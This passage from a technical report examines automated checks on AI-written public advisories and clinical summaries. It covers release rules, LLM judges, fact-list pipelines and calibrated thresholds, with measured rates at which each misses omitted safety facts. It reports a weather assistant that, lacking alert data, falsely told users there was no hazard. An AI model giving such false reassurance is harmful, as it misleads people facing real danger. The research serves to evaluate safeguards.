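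| Study | Share passed | Who checked the passes | Passes that should have been held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, first month | 77.6% | Two reviewers, all samples | 5 of 10,828 (0.05%) |
| Wang and colleagues, second month | 78.8% | Two reviewers, all samples | 0 of 11,257 |
| Gao and colleagues | 76.8% | Two reviewers, random sample | 0 of 151 |
| Zhu and colleagues, old rules | 49.5% | Expert panel | 203 of 10,394 (2.0%) |
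| Zhu and colleagues, new rules | 73.9% | Expert panel | 442 of 15,511 (2.8%) |
| Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol | About 35% | Comparison with hospital reports | About 10% |
| Ünlü Gül and colleagues | 78% | Seven reviewers, each separately | 6 to 45 of 255 (2% to 18%) |
| Çinpolat | 71% of results | No full comparison | Not measured |

The pass rate is a poor guide to safety, because a program with no rules would pass 100% of reports. Wang and colleagues list rates from other laboratories that range from 52.4% for urine tests in Italy to 99.5% for blood chemistry in the US. The last column is also hard to compare between rows, because the reviewers disagreed about which reports needed holding. When Ünlü Gül and colleagues gave the same 255 passed reports to seven experienced staff, one would have held six and another would have held 45.

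During the trial period at Çinpolat's hospital, staff noticed a fault that none of the program's rules covered. Small changes in voltage or water conductivity sometimes shifted patients' electrolyte results slightly. The program had been passing these results because each was within the limits and close enough to the patient's last one. The laboratory then tightened the limits.

### Rules for text

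An advisory service can copy much of this, as long as its source record contains data that a program can read.

| Laboratory rule | Equivalent for an advisory |
|---|---|
| A recent quality-control result is in order | Every feed the advisory depends on has supplied current data |
| The analyser reports no error | The source record describes a real event, not a test |
| Values fall within limits | Every required field has a plausible value, with no blanks left |
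| The result fits the patient's last one | No earlier warning has disappeared while its hazard remains |
| Related tests agree | Place and time in the text match the record, and each conditional warning appears when its condition holds |

The second row deals with a fault that Fadurudeen found while building the severe-weather study. The US National Weather Service sends test alerts with the status "Test", and all ten tsunami cases in an early version of the dataset were tests. Fadurudeen noticed only because the model recognised one of them. The weather assistant in the study didn't check the status either, so it could have passed a test to a user as a real warning. A rule that accepts only alerts with the status "Actual" solves this.

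A program should check the place and time in the final file against the record just before release, because data can be lost in earlier steps, as the map outline was in the Kenneth Fire alert. The office of Congressman Robert Garcia reports in *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025) that the county cancelled the alert in under three minutes but took 20 to send a corrected one. The software company has since added safeguards. Some people also received late or duplicate alerts, and the office concludes that a timestamp in the message would have reduced the confusion. A program can easily check that the text contains a timestamp and that it matches the record.

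Conditional warnings are harder to check because the program must test a number and then interpret a sentence. For Eastfield, the program can detect that the nitrate reading is above the limit, but it must also determine whether the notice warns parents about baby formula. If it looks for the words "bottled water" and "formula", it will pass "bottled water is not needed for formula" and hold a good warning that says "infant milk". It is safer for the program, rather than the LLM, to supply this warning. The program inserts an approved sentence whenever the reading is too high, then checks that the finished notice contains those exact words. This works for warnings that someone has thought to write in advance.

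### A weather assistant without the alerts

Fadurudeen's November 2026 study tested both kinds of check, although it was not designed to. Fadurudeen had built Stormwise, an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to advise people on preparing for bad weather. He replayed 69 cases based on real alerts through five versions of Stormwise and labelled the responses by hand. He counted a response as false reassurance if it denied that there was an alert or a hazard.

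The production version, which received the alerts, gave no false reassurance in 66 responses. A version with a neutral prompt and no alert data gave false reassurance in 26 of 69. Telling that version to admit that it couldn't see live alerts didn't help. It then gave false reassurance in 31 of 69, an increase that could be due to chance.

Fadurudeen also tried to detect false reassurance automatically, with a program that matched word patterns. It missed 53 of the 57 true cases, and 17 of the 21 responses it flagged were false alarms. The 57 responses described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, rather than stating outright that no alert existed, and the patterns evidently didn't cover most of these wordings. The program's results also wrongly suggested that the instruction to admit the blind spot cut false reassurance from 21.7% to 5.8%, so a developer who relied on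 them would have released an ineffective fix.

All 57 cases came from versions without alert data. A rule that held any response written without a current reply from the alerts feed would have stopped all of them without checking the text. These cases were easy to catch because Fadurudeen had deliberately removed the alerts. A real feed might fail by returning an empty list, which looks the same as a day with no alerts. He therefore recommends that assistants distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked". Stormwise already does this for places outside the US, which it marks as unsupported.

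The required-field check rejected four of the production version's 117 calls, which included quiet days and foreign cities. Three of the four involved real alerts, which is why there are 66 responses and not 69. When Fadurudeen replayed the failed cases, they needed almost the entire length allowed for a response, so the model had probably run out of room. The check kept incomplete guidance from going out, but those users would have received nothing during an active alert. An advisory service needs a fallback to send, such as the official alert, while a person resolves the hold.

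Although the result was 0 in 66, the true rate could be as high as 5.5%, and the cases included no tornado warnings or alerts of the highest severity. Fadurudeen, the only rater, first labelled six of the production responses as false reassurance, then reclassified them after writing more detailed categories. The production version received only the alert's headline and a few basic fields, without the official instructions, so a live feed didn't guarantee that the model had the necessary safety advice.

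Some responses were still missing safety information despite the result of 0 in 66. Four of the production responses addressed a different hazard from the one in the alert, even though the alert data had arrived and every required field was filled. A rule that checked for the hazard's name might have caught those four. Three others acknowledged the alert but then played it down, and a check for required words would probably have passed them.

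## Using language models to find missing facts

A fixed rule can find an approved nitrate warning in Eastfield's notice but can't recognise the same warning in other words. An LLM can read the notice and the laboratory feed together, so the obvious method is to give both to a second model and ask whether anything is missing. Developers call a model that assesses text this way an LLM judge. Judges are cheap to run and fairly good at spotting false statements, but they mostly fail to spot omissions. The methods that do better still miss more than half of the omissions.

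### Asking whether anything is missing

Fox and colleagues tested this method in August 2026 on the benchmark they had built by removing known facts from corrected clinical notes. They used 293 of its omission pairs, all 202 pairs with added or altered content, and the 112 clean notes from which those pairs were made.

The researchers built eight judges, one for every combination of three two-way choices. Each judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked it once, or eight times and combined the answers. The cheapest combination cost $0.004 per note.

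Their main measure, paired discrimination, compares a judge's answers on the two notes in a pair:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. One judge scored the note with the omission lower than the other note in 27% of pairs, the same in 63%, and higher in 10%. Ties count as half, so its result was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585.

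The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Even these low figures overstate how well the judges would do in a live service, where they would have to flag or pass each advisory without a clean version to compare it with. On single notes, the two judges that checked completeness and answered yes or no flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones. The best judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing its threshold didn't help.

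Fox works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI output, and the paper recommends a method that the team designed. The team has published its benchmark, prompts and nearly all of its judgements, so others can check the work. Two university groups have also found that models are poor at noticing what is missing.

### Why absence is hard for a model

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 LLMs on an easier task. The models received poems, number sequences and code changes, along with copies that had about a tenth of the lines removed, and had to identify the missing lines. Ordinary file-comparison software can do this almost perfectly. The best model averaged 71% on F1, a score that combines the share of missing lines a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

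When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher.

The researchers attribute this to attention, the mechanism an LLM uses to compare each piece of text with the other pieces present and draw information from those that match. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line leaves nothing to match. To test this explanation, they put a marker wherever they had deleted a line, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for a service whose advisories are usually missing only one fact.

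Nobody can mark the gaps in a finished advisory without already knowing what it lacks. But a service can build labelled slots into its template, so that a missing warning leaves a blank that a program can detect.

### Better instructions and more votes

Much of the effort to improve a judge goes into its instructions. The prompt for Composo's own production judge included an instruction not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that line didn't improve the judge's detection rate on omissions, which went from 16.4% to 13.1%. Telling it to report significant omissions raised the rate to 25.6%, and false alarms stayed at 12.1% throughout. This was the only wording change that increased detection without increasing false alarms, and the judge's paired discrimination was still just 0.556.

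Other changes mainly made the judges flag more or fewer notes overall, both flawed and sound. Fox and colleagues showed this on MEDEC, a separate collection of medical texts that contain wrong statements but no omissions. Adding an instruction to check for completeness raised the share of flawed texts flagged from 88% to 97%, but it also raised the share of sound texts flagged from 53% to 73%. With false alarms held at 10%, the prompts with and without the instruction had identical detection rates.

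The team also tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Starting from the best of the eight judges, GEPA found a prompt that passed the acceptance test. On 47 consultations GEPA had not used, the new prompt improved paired discrimination by 0.004, far less than the judge's scores varied from one run to the next.

Letting one judge model reason at length before answering raised its score from 0.570 to 0.670 on 151 pairs set aside for testing. But this made almost no difference with the team's best handwritten prompt, which included eight worked examples. Reasoning also improved performance on added and altered content, so omissions remained the weak point.

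### Other models and other researchers

Fox and colleagues reran two of the eight judges on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with identical prompts. Paired discrimination was 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content, so the gap wasn't limited to the first model.

A Gemini judge that gave each note a single score, one note at a time, flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of clean ones, compared with 4.7% and 5.7% for the original model using the same prompt. Treating any Gemini score below 10 as a flag caught 44.9% of omissions with a 9.6% false alarm rate, but the researchers picked that threshold after seeing the scores. Gemini can't run with its reasoning switched off, which may account for some of the improvement. One model's failure still isn't enough reason for a service to rule out the plain question.

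DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, report less encouraging results. They tested three models as judges of chatbot answers to medical questions, each with several scoring schemes. They measured AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random incomplete answer worse than a random complete one, with ties counted as half. Excluding one circular test, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have needed to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

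Adding worked examples to the prompt led one model to flag 47% of the incomplete answers, up from 4%. The published precision figures imply that it also flagged more than a quarter of the complete answers, up from about 1%.

Even when a language model judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they named the same omission in only about a quarter of cases, and in 30% their reasons had nothing in common. In one case, a clinician wanted a pregnant weightlifter warned about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge flagged a missing list of symptoms that should make her stop exercising. If a service used that judge to trigger automatic rewrites, the new answer would be longer but still lack the warning about falling weights.

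These judges had no source record, so they had to use general medical knowledge to work out what a complete answer would contain. On the larger of the two datasets, a model also did the grading against the clinicians' criteria. The figures therefore don't apply directly to a judge that can compare Eastfield's notice with its feed. Fox and colleagues also mention a study of mental-health chatbots in which judges did better on omissions than on invented content. They attribute this result to the study's different task and measure.

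### Listing the facts first

A model does better when it has something specific to look for. The most accurate version of the method that Fox and colleagues recommend, which they call a pipeline, works like this:

1. Give a model the source record without the advisory, and have it list the facts that a complete advisory needs.
2. Have a model check that list against the source, delete unsupported or duplicate entries, and grade the rest by severity.
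3. For each fact, ask a model whether the advisory states it fully, partly or not at all.
4. Take a second look at every fact marked absent, and require a quotation from the advisory before changing the answer.
5. Flag the advisory if any critical fact is still absent.

For Eastfield, step 3 would replace "Is anything missing?" with "Does the notice tell parents not to make formula with tap water?" The model can search the notice for that instruction. Steps 1 and 2 would be much easier for a service with a completeness specification, because people would already have decided which facts matter and how much.

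Listing facts to find omissions goes back at least to MED-OMIT, a 2023 method for medical summaries. Fox and colleagues measured which part of this approach helps. On the 151 test pairs, a judge without a fact list scored 0.570. Giving it the list but asking for one overall score raised that to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, with a similar list but a separate answer for each fact, reached 0.786. About a third of the improvement therefore came from having the list, and the rest came from answering fact by fact.

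Detection also depends on how the answers are combined. The pipeline checked about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact barely changes the share of facts covered. That share averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. Flagging notes with low coverage caught 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Applying the rule in step 5 to the same answers caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

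On the full benchmark, the pipeline caught 24.6% of notes with an omission, with a 2.7% false-alarm rate. For critical omissions alone, it caught 39.7%. Extending the rule to less serious facts raised overall detection to 59.0%, but it also flagged 35.7% of clean notes. A cruder version checked about 62 unedited facts and flagged any note that didn't cover them all. It flagged 98.7% of clean notes, showing that an overlong list makes a detector useless even if its individual answers are good.

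### The same method in one prompt

In an early trial, GEPA had independently produced much the same procedure, in a long prompt that tells the model to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one. The prompt did poorly at first because the judges had no allowance for reasoning. With a large allowance, they gave most clean notes exactly 10 out of 10, so Fox and colleagues flagged any note that scored lower. A majority vote over three runs caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and 58.9% of those with a critical omission, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%.

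The long prompt costs $0.046 a note and the pipeline $0.45, or about $28 and $270 an hour at 600 advisories an hour. The researchers describe the long prompt as a single call, so if the price covers only one, taking the majority of three would cost about $83 an hour. Roughly 90% of the pipeline's cost comes from listing and grading the facts. A service that already has a specification could avoid much of that cost and pay mainly for the checks, at about $0.04 a note.

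The pipeline costs more than the long prompt, but its flags are also more useful. Each flag gives the missing fact, its severity and a quote from the source, whereas the long prompt returns only a score, so a reviewer has to search the whole record. The severity grades should be treated with some caution. A physician on the team regraded ten of the facts behind the pipeline's flags and considered all ten clinically important, but called only one critical at first, and six after seeing more context.

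The pipeline is poor at detecting invented content, because adding a falsehood doesn't remove any required fact. A service that uses it would need a second judge for false statements. The long prompt doesn't have this weakness and scored 0.978 on added and altered content.

The researchers finalized both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, which can make a method look better than it is. However, the pipeline's detection rate was no worse on the 162 omission pairs not used to choose its rule, of which it caught 27.8%.

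A more serious worry is that the pipeline resembles the process that produced the benchmark's answer key, which might give it an unfair advantage. To test this, the physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, without knowing which had flagged what. The physician sided with the pipeline on all ten, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because the sample was small and the physician was part of the research team.

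### Facts repeated elsewhere

In 57 of the 293 omission pairs, Fox and colleagues removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of these and the long prompt caught four. The surviving restatements were under a different heading about 90% of the time. For example, an allergy might be missing from the allergy list but still appear in the doctor's reasoning about treatment.

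Whether this is a failure depends on where readers look. Excluding the 57 pairs raises detection on the benchmark to about 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the long prompt. These figures may be fairer for short advisories that people read in full. For long advisories, the researchers suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

### What happened on real notes

The researchers had removed one fact from each benchmark note, but real notes are messier. Fox and colleagues ran the detectors, with their rules unchanged, on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. Earlier checks had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and found no errors in the other 174.

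The pipeline now caught 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but it also flagged 22.4% of the others. The long prompt caught 85.1% and flagged 44.2% of the others. Detection rates had roughly doubled, but false alarm rates were seven or eight times as high as before. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts absent per real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. With the long prompt, only 56% of the notes in which nobody had found an error received a perfect 10.

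Some of the flags counted as false alarms were probably correct. A note could still lack a fact even if the earlier checks found nothing, so 22.4% and 44.2% are upper limits. False alarms are still a serious practical problem, because a reviewer has to check every flag to find out which ones are right.

When only scores below 8 were flagged, the long prompt had a detection rate of 32.2% and a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The researchers chose that threshold using the same 261 notes, so it may do worse on new ones. Before the change, the prompt's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products, so a service would need to set the threshold using its own advisories. The researchers did not reset the pipeline's rule for the real notes, so they have not shown a setting that keeps its false-alarm rate below 10% on those notes.

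The pipeline tended to flag notes for the right reason. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in about three quarters of those 45 it named the same missing fact as the earlier checks. This share is a rough estimate because the researchers matched the facts by shared words.

### Learning from past summaries

The pipeline uses a model to determine what matters for each new record. Lin and colleagues instead trained their detector, OmitEHR, on admissions at an academic medical centre to learn which parts of a patient's record clinicians tend to include when they summarise a hospital stay.

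The researchers collected records from 5,000 admissions, containing 2.9 million sentences, and used most of them for training. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence by whether the clinician's summary stated it directly, covered it indirectly or left it out. A much smaller model then learned to predict whether a sentence would appear in the summary, using its wording, its position, how often it recurred and the rest of the record.

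To check a new AI-written summary, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in the record and takes the top 100. An LLM checks whether the summary covers each one, and OmitEHR returns those the summary doesn't cover. The LLM never checks more than 100 sentences, so its cost stays about the same however long the record is. Checking one summary took 17.7 to 19.5 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on the LLM. Having an LLM score every sentence for importance took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long and cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much.

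At 600 summaries an hour, one arrives every six seconds, so if each check takes 20 seconds, a service would need to run three or four at once. That delay would be harmless for a hospital summary and for most public warnings.

The lower cost didn't reduce accuracy. In the two clinicians' review of 25 summaries, OmitEHR averaged 5.64 confirmed omissions per summary, against 3.32 for the version in which an LLM scored every sentence. The gap was proportionally wider when both clinicians had to agree, at 2.84 against 0.68. The two versions did about equally well on the highest-ranked candidate.

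These counts measure how often OmitEHR's suggestions were right, but not how many omissions it missed. Clinicians would have had to read every record in full to find that out. On average, the top 100 contained 52% of the sentences labeled as belonging in the summary. Many records had more than 100 such sentences, so the cutoff alone meant some would go unchecked. The reviewers also saw an AI-written explanation beside each candidate and were given no decoys, which may have made them more likely to agree.

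OmitEHR also doesn't determine which summaries to hold. In 24 of the 25 summaries, it found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed, so a service that held every such summary would hold nearly all of them. It would be more useful to someone already reading an advisory. Lin and colleagues also suggest giving its findings back to the writing model to revise the summary.

Past public alerts would be a problem as training data because they leave out so much. They also contain few examples of rare hazards. If only three of a water company's past notices mentioned nitrate, a model trained on them would be unlikely to rank a high nitrate reading near the top. A written specification can include the nitrate warning before it has ever been needed.

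### Altering the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) looks for omissions by changing the source while keeping the summary fixed. An LLM can calculate how probable a summary is given a source. Changing a fact in the source should make the summary less probable if the summary contains that fact, but should make little difference if the summary leaves it out.

They measure the average log-probability of the summary's tokens:

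ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

dependence on the fact = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

S is the summary, T is its number of tokens, X is the original source, and X′ is the source with one fact altered. A low dependence score is a sign that the summary omits that fact. The researchers average the score over up to three replacements to make it less sensitive to any one choice.

In one source, nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. The researchers changed this figure to two thirds, one half and one third in turn. The probability of a summary with the original figure fell more than that of a summary with the phrase "a large share".

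On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, this method reached an AUC of 0.764 to 0.825 across four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best alternative tested, which checked whether the summary implied the fact, reached 0.640. Replacing the right alteration with one meant for another example lowered results almost to chance, so the method was responding to the specific fact being checked.

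It also responded to wording. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in one source reversed the result for a pair. When Karkehabadi and colleagues corrected for the effect of harmless rewording, AUC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. This sensitivity to wording is a serious weakness for checking advisories, which often turn technical records into plain language. A notice might properly address the nitrate reading by telling parents to use bottled water, without repeating a word of the laboratory's entry.

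The method also requires someone to name the fact in advance and write believable alternatives to it, and the service needs a model that gives the probability of each token in a text it didn't write. For a list of 38 facts with three alternatives each, the model would have to score the summary 115 times. The test was small, and in examples like "a large share" the summary had made the fact vague but hadn't lost it entirely. At present the method looks better suited to checking a few critical facts than to screening everything.

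### Comparing words by meaning

*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) describes EmbedKDECheck, a detector that finds omissions without an LLM and so needs much less computation. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together, to look for words in the source that are far from every word in the summary. The paper gives the example of a report that a patient had a hepatectomy (removal of part of the liver) and no infection afterwards. If the summary says only that the patient had surgery, "hepatectomy" and "infection" have few summary words near them. The most isolated word sets the score for the whole summary.

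EmbedKDECheck runs on an ordinary processor with 2.4 GB of memory, so a hospital can keep patient data on its own machines. It caught 88% of the summaries with omissions, and 93% of its flags were correct. The test set had equal numbers of complete and incomplete summaries, so these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the complete ones.

That looks far better than the long prompt's 36.9% at 6.2%, but the test was far easier. Oukelmoun and colleagues used 674 synthetic French medical reports and made the incomplete summaries by deleting about half the sentences in a report before summarising it, because smaller deletions often removed nothing important. A detector that works when half a report is missing may still fail to catch a single missing fact. Karkehabadi and colleagues' own English version had an AUC of 0.501 on their meeting summaries, no better than guessing, although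 they may not have reproduced the original exactly.

The design also suggests some weaknesses. An unusual word isn't always important, so the laboratory's sample number might stand out more than the nitrate reading. Because the method compares words one by one, it could also miss a "not" that reverses a warning, as a keyword search could. It could still be an inexpensive way to flag badly flawed summaries, such as those cut off halfway.

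### Flags an hour

Of the 600 advisories the service writes each hour, six lack a critical fact. The number of flags its three reviewers would face each hour is those six multiplied by a detection rate, plus the other 594 multiplied by a false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Tested on | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags an hour | Real omissions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | Benchmark | 8.3% | 6.5% | 39 | 0.5 |
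| Gemini judge, one score | Benchmark | 19.9% | 2.1% | 14 | 1.2 |
| Pipeline | Benchmark | 24.6% | 2.7% | 17 | 1.5 |
| Long prompt | Benchmark | 36.9% | 6.2% | 39 | 2.2 |
| Pipeline | Real notes | 51.7% | 22.4% | 136 | 3.1 |
| Long prompt | Real notes | 85.1% | 44.2% | 268 | 5.1 |
| Long prompt, new threshold | Real notes | 32.2% | 5.2% | 33 | 1.9 |

The reviewers can read 36 advisories an hour. At its benchmark rates, the pipeline would flag 17 an hour, so they could read all of those and 19 others. They would find 1.5 real omissions an hour among the flags, about four times as many as in 36 advisories chosen at random. Another 4.5 omissions an hour, or roughly 108 a day, would still go out. The long prompt would find more, but it would flag 39 advisories an hour, slightly more than the reviewers can read.

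Since the service's six omissions are all critical, the detection rates for critical omissions may be a better guide. At those rates, the pipeline would find 2.4 real omissions an hour and the long prompt 3.5, with only one or two more flags. But the benchmark can count a fact as critical even if omitting it would not cause serious harm.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain because the pipeline raised only three flags on the 112 clean notes and the long prompt only seven. The 95% confidence intervals are about 7 to 47 flags an hour for the pipeline and about 21 to 75 for the long prompt. If the service's advisories are as untidy as the real scribe notes, both detectors would raise more flags than the reviewers could handle until someone reset the thresholds.

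All of these rates come from clinical notes. A water notice has far fewer facts to check than a consultation, which should reduce the cost and the false alarms, but this is an untested guess. Reviewers might also need less than the assumed five minutes per flag, because each flag identifies the fact to check. If they check only that fact, though, they could miss a second omission in the same advisory.

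## Setting thresholds that limit missed omissions

A detector that returns scores needs a threshold, and developers often try several on past data and keep the one that does best. Fox and colleagues chose the long prompt's new threshold this way, so it came with no limit on what it would miss in other notes. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford method that uses labelled examples to set a threshold with such a limit for omissions in medical summaries.

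### One threshold

The simplest case is a detector with a single threshold. Developers need a calibration set, a sample of documents in which someone has already labelled the errors. They also need a loss, a number from 0 to 1 for how badly the detector did on one document, and a limit α on the average loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the threshold that flags least among those for which

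(sum of the losses on n documents + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 stands for the next document, which the formula counts as a total failure to be safe.

CARE uses this rule for hallucinations. A summary's loss is 1 if any hallucinated sentence goes unflagged, and 0 otherwise. With 86 labelled summaries and α = 0.15, the threshold may leave hallucinated sentences unflagged in at most 12 summaries, because (12 + 1)/(86 + 1) is just under 15%.

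The rule works only if flagging more never increases the loss and future documents resemble the calibration set. Even then, the limit applies only to the average loss over many possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of pixels that a program missed when outlining gut polyps. Over 1,000 repetitions, the share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many runs must have exceeded 10%. A service calibrates once, so it would rather have some assurance about the threshold it got.

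### Two scores for each source sentence

To find omissions, CARE has GPT-5-mini rate each sentence of the source record five times for importance and five times for whether the summary covers it. The ratings are averaged into an importance score and a non-coverage score, both from 0 to 1. CARE shows a sentence to the reviewer if its importance score is at least τ and its non-coverage score is at least γ.

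In one consultation, a man with heart failure sees his doctor after an emergency visit. The thresholds are τ = 0.15 and γ = 0.05. The doctor's greeting scores 0 for importance, so CARE doesn't show it. The patient's admission that he sometimes eats salty food scores 0.9 for importance but 0 for non-coverage, because the summary mentions it, so CARE doesn't show that either. The doctor's remark that the patient has no vision problems after cataract surgery scores 0.5 for importance and 1 for non-coverage, so CARE shows it to the reviewer. CARE shows 6 of the 38 turns, including both that the summary omitted. Neither omission looks dangerous. CARE's labels mark what belongs in a good summary, which includes much more than critical facts.

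The loss for a document is

loss = true omissions not shown / all true omissions

and is 0 if the document has no omissions. GPT-5 supplied the labels for "true omissions", using a human-written summary as a guide to what mattered.

CARE's calibration should keep the average loss on future documents at or below α, with at least 1 − δ confidence. Bedi and colleagues used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.05. If they repeated the calibration on fresh samples, no more than 5% of the resulting threshold pairs should have a true average loss above 0.15.

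### Testing the pairs in order

To find such a pair, CARE borrows a procedure from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, which treats each possible setting as unsafe until the calibration data show otherwise:

1. Before looking at any labels, fix α, δ and the list of threshold pairs. CARE tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 for both thresholds, which makes 441 pairs.
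2. Sort the pairs by τ + γ, smallest first. The list starts with the most permissive pair, (0, 0), which shows the reviewer the whole source and so misses nothing.
3. Take the first pair and calculate its average loss on the calibration set. Turn this into a p-value, an upper bound on the chance of seeing an average that low if the true average were above α.
4. If the p-value is at most δ, certify the pair and test the next one. Stop at the first pair that fails.
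5. Use whichever certified pair shows reviewers the fewest sentences.

If no pair passes, the reviewer gets the full source.

The p-value is the smaller of two bounds:

exp(−n × [L ln(L/α) + (1 − L) ln((1 − L)/(1 − α))])

e × P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ nL, rounded up)

L is the average loss on the n calibration documents, capped at α. At CARE's settings, a pair tested on 350 documents passes only if L is at most about 11%. With 86 documents, the limit drops to about 6.5%.

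Even with hundreds of pairs tested, the chance of certifying any unsafe pair is at most δ, because the earliest unsafe pair on the list would have to pass first, and the chance of that is at most δ. The order must therefore not depend on the calibration labels, or someone could move unsafe pairs that look safe by chance to the front. Step 5 can use the labels because the limit holds for all the certified pairs at once. Compared with using the last pair certified, step 5 cut the number of sentences shown by a factor of 1.04 to 3.6.

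Any order fixed in advance is valid, but a poor one stops early and leaves reviewers more to read. Bedi and colleagues set aside a third of the calibration documents to learn a better order, which reduced reading on two of their five datasets and increased it on the other three.

### How many labelled documents

If a pair misses nothing at all on the calibration set, its p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ. No pair can pass unless

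(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

For α = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, 18 documents are too few (0.85¹⁸ = 0.054) and 19 are enough (0.85¹⁹ = 0.046). With the same δ, α = 0.05 requires 59 documents and α = 0.01 requires 299.

These are minimums for a perfect record, and a service that labels only 19 documents will get a very cautious rule. Extra labels mostly reduce how much reviewers have to read, rather than the number of misses. With 25 labelled consultations, CARE showed reviewers an average of 34 of about 51 sentences. That average fell to 22 with 50 labelled consultations and to between 16 and 17 with 75.

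### Results on five kinds of document

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five datasets, randomly splitting each one 100 times into 70% for calibration and 30% for testing. The datasets contained 123 consultations and 500 documents of each of the other types. The last column gives the loss when they calibrated only the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated non-coverage threshold.

| Source record | Sentences in source | Average loss | Share of source shown | Documents with an omission not shown | Average loss, second threshold uncalibrated |
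|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 52 | 5.7% | 29.3% | 11.9% | 36.5% |
| Hospital-stay notes | 115 | 10.4% | 62.0% | 63.0% | 49.8% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 2.0% | 26.4% | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| Notes behind discharge summaries | 359 | 9.1% | 65.7% | 93.6% | 46.0% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 7.4% | 72.2% | 55.9% | 46.3% |

The average loss stayed below the 15% limit on all five datasets. Common ways of choosing thresholds did worse. Setting both thresholds to 0.5 exceeded the limit on three datasets, and choosing the pair with the best F1 exceeded it on four, with losses of 27% to 48%.

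For an average discharge summary, the reviewer still has to read 236 of 359 source sentences, and many of those are false alarms. In 16 of the hospital-stay records, GPT-5 labelled about 15% of source sentences as omissions, so a rule that shows 62% of sentences must mostly show sentences that don't need adding.

Calibration can't make a weak detector more accurate. When Bedi and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the average loss on consultations stayed within the limit, at 4.4%, but only because the reviewer was shown 84% of source sentences instead of 29%. Newer models may distinguish omissions from other sentences better and so need fewer flags to meet the same limit.

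### Why both thresholds need calibrating

The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a filter to a calibrated rule. Calibrating importance alone gives a valid rule, but it shows every important sentence, including those the summary already covers. If a developer then filters out the sentences that GPT-5-mini classifies as covered, the filter also hides some that are missing from the summary. The original calibration did not account for these losses, so its limit on missed omissions no longer applies.

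*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the importance-only rule to build summaries out of source sentences. The rule suits that task because a summary should include every important sentence. When used as an omission check with the same limit as CARE, it shows 1.1 to 2.3 times as many sentences as CARE does.

Two alternatives to CARE's sequence are also valid. A developer can multiply the two scores and calibrate one threshold on the product, or calibrate each threshold separately with half the α and half the δ. On chest X-rays, both methods required less reading than CARE (19% and 15% of sentences, against 26%), but CARE required the least on three of the other four datasets. With any of these methods, the limit depends on including every filter that affects the final decision in the calibration.

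### What an average can hide

A rule that misses one of 20 omissions in a document has a loss of only 0.05 for that document, so CARE could keep its average loss under 15% while failing to show at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the long documents. Catching the other 19 omissions does not make up for missing the nitrate warning.

The loss is also averaged across documents, so a low average can hide failures on individual ones. Most consultations had a loss of zero, but in at least 1% of them CARE showed none of the omissions. A water company could meet its overall limit with a rule that works on routine notices but fails on every notice about a rare contaminant. Calibrating each type of advisory separately would prevent this, but each type would then need its own labelled sample.

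### Whose omissions the limit covers

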